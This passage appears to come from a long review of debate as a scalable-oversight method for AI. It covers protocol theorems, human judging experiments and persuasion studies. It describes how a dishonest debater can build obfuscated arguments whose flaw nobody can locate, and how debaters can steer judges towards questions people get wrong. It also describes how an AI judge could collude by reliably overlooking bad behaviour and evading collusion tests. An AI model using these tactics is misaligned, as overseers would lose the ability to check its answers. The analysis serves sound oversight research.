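Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the conclusion holds if all the pieces do. Here the pieces are probabilities, and combining them requires knowing how they depend on each other. These dependencies can be hard to spot. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third. Dependencies also arise because research agents share training data and human reviewers share biases. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its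 choice.

This is a good criticism of the model, though debate may handle the problem better than the criticism implies. Bob has good reason to point out that Alice's ten papers rest on one theory, just as Alice had reason to mention the passport. But Bob can only point out connections he knows about, and the judge would still have to say how likely the theory is to be true, which is another fuzzy question.

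### Philosophical questions

Wei Dai is concerned with questions unlike any the judge has met before. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as the very slow process people use when they have no established method for finding an answer. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, but there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that is enough to settle every philosophical one. People can keep changing their minds without ever knowing whether they have reached the right answer.

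Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how we do both. Dai sees no reason to be confident that an AI can safely learn only how people evaluate ideas and then search for the ideas that score best. The same worry applies to debate, where the judge evaluates ideas and the debaters, who are trying to win, supply them.

In a later exchange with Irving, Dai argued that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to talk out of them. Analytic and continental philosophers have diverged, and even within one tradition philosophers confidently hold incompatible views. Dai hopes humanity makes philosophical progress if left alone, but thinks the process is fragile and probably wouldn't survive much outside pressure from something optimising for a particular result. A capable debater exerts this kind of pressure.

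Irving broadly shared the concern but thought it less likely to be decisive. He compared current philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before anyone had relativity or quantum theory. Debaters could similarly argue that a question lies outside the range where people's theories are known to work, and the judge could decline to answer it. The AI might then know an answer that people couldn't use. Irving accepted that this is tolerable only if nobody needs the answer to keep up with rival AI systems. Dai objected that nobody can say precisely where the range ends for philosophy, unlike for physics.

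Dai's point about fragility is a criticism of how the model is applied, while the claim that no fixed number of rounds may be enough is a criticism of the model itself, because every debate theorem assumes a game that ends. The second criticism is much more speculative. Some disputes have lasted for centuries, but that doesn't show that capable debaters couldn't settle them.

### Whether the judge wants the truth

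Some critics think scalable oversight assumes alignment from the start. In an online discussion of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, one critic objected that somebody has to give the debaters or the judge the goal of finding the truth. One of the paper's authors replied that the debaters don't need this goal. The theorems assume that the debaters are capable, and the game is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy whatever the debaters want. The author added that many theorems show only that honesty is one winning strategy, and that training may not find it. The theorems do assume that the judge wants the truth, but the author saw nothing wrong with that.

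The critic accepted this assumption for human judges, and it does seem reasonable, at least when little else is at stake. (Collman's judge also wants the truth, but cares more about a safer world.) The critic replied, however, that the judge may be another AI, in which case the assumption seemed wild.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects human oversight to be too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful AI, so it proposes using cheaper AI systems as judges for much of this work. It recognises that an AI judge could itself be misaligned and deliberately let bad behaviour pass, which it calls collusion.

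One remedy is to use the previous generation of AI, which trainers have already aligned, to judge the next. The critic and the author disagreed about this, and neither offered evidence. The critic doubted that any fully aligned model exists, and expected each generation to be no better aligned than the one before. The author thought alignment could either improve or worsen, because a more powerful model is better at finding situations in which a model would misbehave, and trainers can use these to train its successor.

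The other remedy is to test the judge for collusion. A colluding judge can protect a particular kind of bad behaviour only by overlooking it reliably, because reporting even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away. Trainers can therefore create artificial failures by making small changes to real examples, and check whether the judge reports them. This could still fail if the judge and the system it oversees coordinate on some feature that the artificial examples lack, but that may be hard. Trainers who rely on such tests don't have to assume that the judge has the right goals, only that the tests cover what it might be hiding.

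An AI judge with the right goals could also be bad at judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

The dispute over AI judges does not affect the theorems, because *H* gives the same verdicts whether a person or a machine computes them. But if developers use debate to show that an AI is aligned, and need an aligned AI to judge the debate, their argument is circular unless they have some other reason to trust the judge.

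## Whether hard arguments can be cut into pieces a person can check

Views of the ideal verifier differ first on whether a person can check a hard argument one piece at a time. The debate theorems assume that a person can. According to Harth's Factored Cognition Hypotheses, this may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

In the example of the proof thousands of pages long, Bob defends the disputed lemma by saying it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands neither, so the debate continues until it reaches the inference about free functors. The judge can check that inference by logic alone, but can't tell whether the three statements it rests on are true, or whether their words mean the same thing each time. For example, left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, which is weaker than being identical, and a judge who has never seen the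 term can't tell whether this matters. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, leaving the judge to depend on the other debater to object.

The example also assumes that a debater who thinks the proof is wrong can name the first mistake. A debater who knows only that there is a mistake somewhere in thousands of pages cannot point to a specific lemma.

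### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that their team at OpenAI staged between people in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

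Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Debates without a fixed structure didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. They therefore limited each argument to two to four claims and 250 characters in total. Each debater could object to the other's claims, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge decided the debate based on the last round.

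Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over. If the opponent questioned whether the displacement increases, "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the opponent questioned whether water spills over, it meant the ice and the air. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. (Nobody can copy a person, but a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in.)

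Another rule made debaters give up a few points to choose which claim the debate turned to next. An honest debater wins the points back by exposing the flaw, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding any. This works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that these rules didn't fix. A dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate.

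Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice says that it has no smaller factors. She picks some number *X* and splits her claim in two: there are no factors below *X*, and there are none above it. Bob can run a test that shows the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so he knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

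Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, because Bob can prove that his test works and explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. A commenter also asks why the judge couldn't check Bob's whole proof, and it seems the judge could, since the proof is so short.

A more general recipe for such arguments needs no special numbers. Suppose Alice has to defend a false answer *F*. She picks a related statement *A* that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

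1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Since *F* is false, exactly one of these is false, but Bob would have to find out whether *A* is true to know which. When he challenges either claim, Alice splits it in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom. One is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Even if Bob is certain from his own reasoning that *F* is false, he can only give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true.

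The judge sees much the same thing when the argument is honest, because one debater still presents a long argument and the other still insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where. Honest arguments also grew long in the team's physics debates. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom of the argument was that one thought it roughly 100% likely to be true and the other 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

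Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. An expert may find such an argument suspicious, perhaps because its approach is unusually messy. But this suspicion comes from having solved many problems, so it is hard to justify to someone without that experience.

The evidence that these arguments work is informal. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Barnes said that the team had written several and judged by eye that they would be hard to refute, but had not shown this robustly by experiment. The logical recipe proves that such arguments exist, but it is unknown how often a debater could use one successfully on a real question.

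### What an unlimited verifier leaves out

A verifier who could read the whole argument would catch the flaw by checking each of the 1,024 claims once, without knowing in advance where to look. Two debaters with unlimited computation would also find it, which is why the PSPACE theorem is still correct. But a real judge follows one path and needs Bob to choose it, and Bob can't choose well if he can't find the flaw. So anyone who defends debate by appealing to what an unlimited verifier would conclude overlooks the debaters' limits as well as the judge's.

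Irving describes debate and amplification as ways to speed up the evaluation of a very large computation. One can ask whether the full computation, with every branch explored, would be safe, and whether training that follows only some branches gives a result close to it. An obfuscated argument leaves the full computation intact but causes training to give a wrong result. Amplification has the same weakness, since a question can split into subquestions that the model can't answer, and this may look just like a good decomposition unless someone expands the whole tree.

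Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computation, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw in it, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. In terms of complexity theory, the questions debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions whose answers have a short proof that a verifier can check using random choices.

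Doubly-efficient debate relies on the first kind, because Alice writes out every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument people can check can be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is quite short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate relies on the second kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He states how likely each claim is, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

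1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice's score changes by the difference between Bob's earlier probability and the one his new estimates imply. She gains if she predicted the direction correctly and loses if she didn't.
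5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim. Alice again gains or loses by how far Bob was from the verdict.

Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's.

Suppose Alice's answer holds only if all ten of her subclaims are true. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says her answer is wrong because exactly one subclaim is false, and he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice can't gain by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscation hasn't helped her.

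But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Alice would then gain 0.1 whichever subclaim she picked, although Bob's first estimate was completely wrong, because he has spread one large error across the ten subclaims. To make up for this, the protocol multiplies the rewards by a factor ρ in each round. This protects an honest Alice only if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a much larger error in the conclusion.

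### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition ρ-stability. If each subclaim's value is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

This has to hold for every ε and however the mistakes are related.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a drug works, and everyone has agreed that a majority of nine studies will decide. If she says that six studies support the drug, at least two of the six must be wrong to overturn her conclusion. On average, at most 6ε of them are wrong, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 3ε. This argument is stable with ρ = 3. Other arguments with nine parts do worse:

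| Argument | Mistakes that overturn it | Smallest ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if ε is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine studies support the drug | 2 of 6 | 3 | 15% |
| Five of nine studies support the drug | 1 of 5 | 5 | 25% |
| A proof needs all nine of its steps | 1 of 9 | 9 | 45% |

If the protocol sets ρ at 4, only the first argument meets the condition.

A long proof is a poor fit for this protocol because one wrong lemma may invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and leave the less exact subclaims to debate. When Alice defends a large piece of software, stability requires enough tests that the judgement of whether the code works does not depend on any one of them.

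The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who has a stable argument, and who can answer every question in it, scores on average at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. Here *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. And whatever Alice does, there is a Bob with somewhat more computation than she has who holds her average score to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, she earns at most about 80% of what she could get by being honest.

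The second part doesn't require stability. The protocol may reject a correct argument for being unstable, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making hers unstable. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined as authors. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

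The extra computation can still be large, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 134 million for the nine studies, so in practice each split would have to contain only a few subclaims.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, without providing a way to train him. It constructs him by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody can run this procedure on a hard question. Irving adds that Bob must know what Alice knows, which is reasonable if they are copies of one model. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't handle.

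### Stronger guarantees at a price

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random sampling. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her statements. If the sensitivity is above a threshold ρ, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on it. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if her statement about it was correct.

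The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. It equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable, so the protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. Computing it also gives Bob the probabilities for his choice. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need any idea of which subclaim is false.

If Alice lies about the nine studies and says that six support the drug, at least two of those six don't. Bob picks one of the false ones with probability at least 1/3. Suppose each study's verdict depends on nine features of the study, with at least six of the nine agreeing. The bottom level now has 81 claims, and Bob reaches a false one with probability at least 1/9. Running the debate 26 times catches Alice with a probability of about 95%. If every conclusion needed all nine of its parts, Bob's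 chance per debate could be as low as 1/81. Reaching 95% would then take 242 debates, about three times as many judgements as checking every claim once.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so each does best by being honest whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate covers only the case where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train. Their guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

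However, the number of debates grows with ρ^*d*. If six out of nine parts agree at every level, five levels require 727 debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie, compared with 59,049 claims in the full tree. Ten levels require about 177,000 debates.

No protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. For the five-level tree, Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that Bob and the judge together need at least 219 queries to be right 95% of the time. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree, provided every claim at the bottom is a different question. Because the bound applies to each individual argument, Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human's share to one judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

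Like doubly-efficient debate, both protocols take for granted the method of reaching an answer and the human verdict at the bottom. In the five-level tree, a dishonest Alice may lose as few as one debate in 243, or 0.4%. If the judge mistakenly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice will lose more often than this dishonest one. A rule that rejects an answer after a single loss in 727 debates would then almost always reject the honest Alice's answer.

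### Judges who see one step

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people judge pieces of an argument when they can't see the rest. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw a single step and decided either whether the quotations supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

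People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of 51 claims. The step-by-step method did better with its most favourable settings. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, so judges could recognise some bad arguments without seeing them whole, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

Ought chose these settings after seeing the data. The settings took nearly the most sceptical judgement of each step and accepted the step if that judgement was above 23%. With another reasonable choice, the 25th-percentile judgement and a threshold of 50%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and the method classified 59% of all claims correctly. The results depended so much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false.

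Some flaws were hard to show in a short quotation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Several other passages, taken together, made clear that they were adults. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world, when the reviewer was actually glad that its artistic view of history had spread. Judges overlooked the difference, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, the difficulty was in conveying the flaw rather than finding it, since the second expert had read the whole review.

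Letting experts explain their rebuttals might fix that case. It is less clear what would help when a reviewer conveys that a film is good through a whole paragraph and no single sentence says so. Ought expects larger argument trees to help, but its two-level arguments were not clearly better than its one-level ones. Ought's method also required every step to pass, so one failed step was enough to reject a whole argument, as in a proof, and the method probably rejected some true claims as a result.

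The experiment is limited evidence about harder arguments. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a small tree, and no argument had more than a few steps. The experiment shows that even short arguments can be hard to judge in pieces, but not how the difficulty grows with length.

In an online comment, Irving wrote that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. Testing whether debate beats a baseline on average requires many questions, so experiments tend to use short ones, which leave little room for an obfuscated argument to develop. Irving hopes to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for such arguments directly. But human debaters may not be enough. A reply in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post notes that people may be naturally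 bad at a strategy that AI systems could learn.

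## Whether human mistakes are scattered or systematic

Debaters may narrow a hard argument to a piece that a person can check, but the person may still get it wrong. If these mistakes are scattered, with different people wrong on different questions, a trainer can reduce them by asking more people. A systematic error is one that people predictably make on some kind of question, so asking again gives the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' bound on execution errors allows for occasional mistakes, but it is useless for a check that the reviewer always gets wrong.

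### What a majority vote can repair

If eleven judges each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single judge.

Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. They might each be right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth. Their average is still 70%, but a vote helps much less:

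| Where the mistakes fall | One judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly and independently | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Mostly on one fifth of the questions | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| On the same questions for everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, majority voting lowers accuracy on the hard fifth of the questions. One judge has a 10% chance of getting such a question right, but a majority of eleven has a chance of about 0.03%. A trainer who looked only at average accuracy across all the questions would see an improvement.

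The difference matters even more in training. Scattered mistakes add noise to the reward, and most of it cancels out over many examples. A systematic mistake rewards the same wrong behaviour every time, so the model can learn that behaviour.

Belief bias, people's tendency to favour arguments whose conclusions they already believe, can cause systematic errors. Irving and colleagues propose several remedies. Taking a majority vote helps only if the judges hold different beliefs. Giving better judges more weight requires a way to identify them, and Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's belief bias. Instructions that direct people to what is known, rather than what they believe, can raise scores on science tests. Avoiding the questions that people judge badly would prevent the errors in the middle row of the table, but someone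 would have to identify that fifth of the questions.

Irving and colleagues also expect that optimal debaters would try to influence the judge's bias. This is good if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and bad otherwise.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether it would help to let raters discuss their answers first, or to weight each answer by the rater's confidence. Confidence weighting can correct a shared mistake only if the people who make it are less confident than those who don't. Some debate trials, such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), ask human judges for probabilities so that they can express low confidence when a debate hasn't helped them.

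### Letting Bob overwrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that works without anyone knowing in advance where people go wrong. It assumes only that their mistakes are rare. Let *H*(*x*) be people's answer to a question *x*, and let μ be a distribution that gives the probability of each question coming up. The assumption is that

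P(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε when *x* comes from μ.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it, with two additional rules:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that together make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to a person, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice's statement is false, but people's mistakes would let her win. People answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, so Bob can choose exactly those questions and correct the answers. The debate then goes as it would if people made no mistakes, and Alice loses.

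However, Bob can also overwrite correct answers. Irving shows that, if both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers. If people are equally likely to be asked any of 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite 100 answers. He can therefore defeat an argument that rests on nine answers by overwriting all nine. But if Alice's argument rests on a majority of 1,000 answers and 700 support her, she still has 600 after he reverses 100 of them.

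Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computation. Bob could then protect the debate only against sets of mistakes that he can describe efficiently.

### A fraction of which questions?

An error rate of 1% is informative only if we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters end up asking people. The two could be very different, because a debater gains by steering the debate towards questions that people get wrong.

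For example, suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but half of the questions at the end of debates come from that 1%. In an ordinary debate, people would get at least half of these final questions wrong. If Bob can overwrite the answers to 1% of ordinary questions, he can correct all the mistakes. If he can overwrite the answers to only 1% of the final questions in debates, he can correct about one mistake in 50.

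So the natural distribution gives better protection here, but trainers may not know what it is. They can always find the induced distribution by watching what their debaters ask. In either case, trainers are still assuming that people are wrong on at most ε of the questions.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how debaters can concentrate a judge's mistakes. The judge was a classifier that identified digits from six pixels, like the one that Guan and colleagues later used as an oracle. When the pixels were chosen at random, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In the debate version, two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, but the lies that succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving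 and colleagues think this was probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters know the main question. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether Bob wants to overwrite a particular answer, and restore the saved copy after each reply. To check that Bob stays within his allowance, the trainers draw questions from μ and count how often Cliff says yes, which takes no human judgement. But Cliff has to work out before the debate which answers might matter, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

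### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai asked Irving how to choose ε, since for many important questions nobody has true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving suggested two approaches. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time gives more accurate answers than ordinary raters. If trainers also know μ, they can learn something about ε by comparing the two sets of answers. Otherwise, trainers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected to need it for several safety settings.

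Neither approach fully answers Dai. The comparison with experts misses every mistake the experts share with the raters. The second approach measures how much interference the task can tolerate, which may be less than people's error rate. If a task stops working at 2% interference and people are wrong on 5% of the questions, trainers who settle on 1.9% cover less than half of the mistakes.

Dai's other objection is an analogy with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will eventually stop, which no real program can do in every case. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a program *T* stops, and μ gives every program the same probability. Unless Alice can prove the answer herself, she depends on the oracle's answers about *T* and related programs. These programs are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice loses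 even though the oracle is never wrong. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy is, and Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

The analogy does seem relevant to questions about one particular thing, such as whether a certain AI is scheming. The answer probably depends on a very small share of all the questions that people could answer. Restricting μ to questions about that AI would help Alice, because Bob could then overwrite a smaller part of what she relies on. But people may be wrong more often on these questions, and ε would then have to rise.

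In another comment, Roger Dearnaley argues that the model of human error needs to be much more complex. Some causes produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a particular direction, and a single ε does not distinguish between the two.

### Computations that survive wrong answers

Irving's protocol requires Bob to know where people make mistakes. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that a verifier doesn't need a second debater if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. This is a fraction of the questions in that computation, not of all the questions people might be asked.

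One of their protocols resembles the rewinding protocol, but the AI commits to its record of questions and answers by sending the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. Once the AI has proved that this record leads to the claimed output, the verifier has it reveal 2/ε random entries and puts the same questions to the oracle. If the output is false, the chance that these entries miss every wrong answer is at most

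(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < 1/e² ≈ 14%.

With ε at 5%, this takes 40 human judgements, however long the computation is. The fingerprint is secure only against an AI with limited computation. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against unlimited provers, but the verifier must do more work. Another of their protocols needs only one query and no robustness, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. They suggest this protocol could suit a database, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to be such a polynomial.

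Robustness also offers some protection against people's own mistakes. If people are wrong on less than a fraction ε of the questions in the computation, correcting their answers wouldn't change the output. The AI can't steer the computation towards questions that people get wrong, because the verifier knows in advance how the computation chooses its questions. But one shared misconception could make many answers wrong at once. If 300 out of 1,000 questions depend on the same false theory, people who believe it could get all 300 wrong, which is far more errors than most computations could tolerate.

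Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since an output that a few human mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing each question or taking the majority of several people's answers.

Having several people judge each clause doesn't help with the contract that needs all 1,000 clauses to pass. If 11 people judge each clause, they give 11,000 answers in total, but changing six of them, or about 0.05%, is enough to reverse the verdict on a clause and therefore on the contract. Asking more people about each clause hardly changes this percentage. The verifier would need about 4,000 checks, whereas reading every clause once takes 1,000.

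Tasks whose result depends on an overall pattern look more promising. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. Whether the company routinely underpaid its staff might depend on thousands of payslips, and misjudging a few would make no difference, though a finding of bribery might depend on a single email. A review of caffeine research could also be robust to a few mistakes if most of the studies agree.

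These examples are guesses. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future work, and the later experiment with handwritten digits didn't test any. Guan and colleagues relax the condition. Their protocol requires the computation to be robust only for the case at hand, whereas Chen and colleagues define robustness as holding for every input. The payroll review could then work for a company that underpaid almost everyone, even if it wouldn't work for a borderline case. But the verifier would need some reason to believe the case wasn't borderline.

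### When people know that the AI is usually right

An AI's answer can lead people into shared mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, first re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent fewer messages on average than those who got it wrong (4.5 compared with 5.6), and people who sent none did best. Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested that cross-examining the model helped people succeed.

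Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This alone can beat both. If a model is right 70% of the time and a person knows the answer to one question in five, trusting the model on the rest gives

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%,

although nobody has found a flaw in anything the model wrote. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does. The message counts are fairly weak evidence for this explanation, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway. There was also no such pattern for questions about long stories, where people had too little time to read the story and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

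Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who hadn't read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, and those who had read them were right 73% of the time.

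Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, that the arguments did seem to help on questions the model got wrong. They also looked at 72 conversations in which the person was right although the model's initial guess was wrong. In 40 of these, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions wouldn't help against a model that is consistently wrong.

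In the main experiment, people had more time and could consult other sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, then read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

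Half of the participants also saw six suggestions from GPT-4 for what to research. Overall, people who saw the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time, which is not a significant difference. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they weren't following the model blindly. But people who weighed the evidence correctly would on average become less confident in a wrong answer. Many participants treated finding nothing against an answer as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confidence in wrong answers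 rose even among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers were much closer together. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, scores would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The actual standard deviation in the group without research suggestions was four. Perhaps people who trusted the same model were right and wrong on the same questions, or some questions may have been hard for everyone. In either case, a vote among eleven of them would achieve little on those questions.

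Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, and both used models from 2023. Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply only to simple protocols like these.

### What persuasion implies about judging truth

If people make systematic errors, a persuasive AI might learn to exploit them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In their first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person arguing for the policy, without being told which, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, shifted ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems shifted ratings by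 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In another study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months, and its effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading does little to protect debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away.

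None of this shows that people are bad at judging what is true. Most policy questions have no answer key, and someone who changes their mind may have heard a good argument. The participants also heard only one side and earned nothing extra for being right. In a debate, both sides would be equally skilled AI systems, so their persuasiveness might cancel out.

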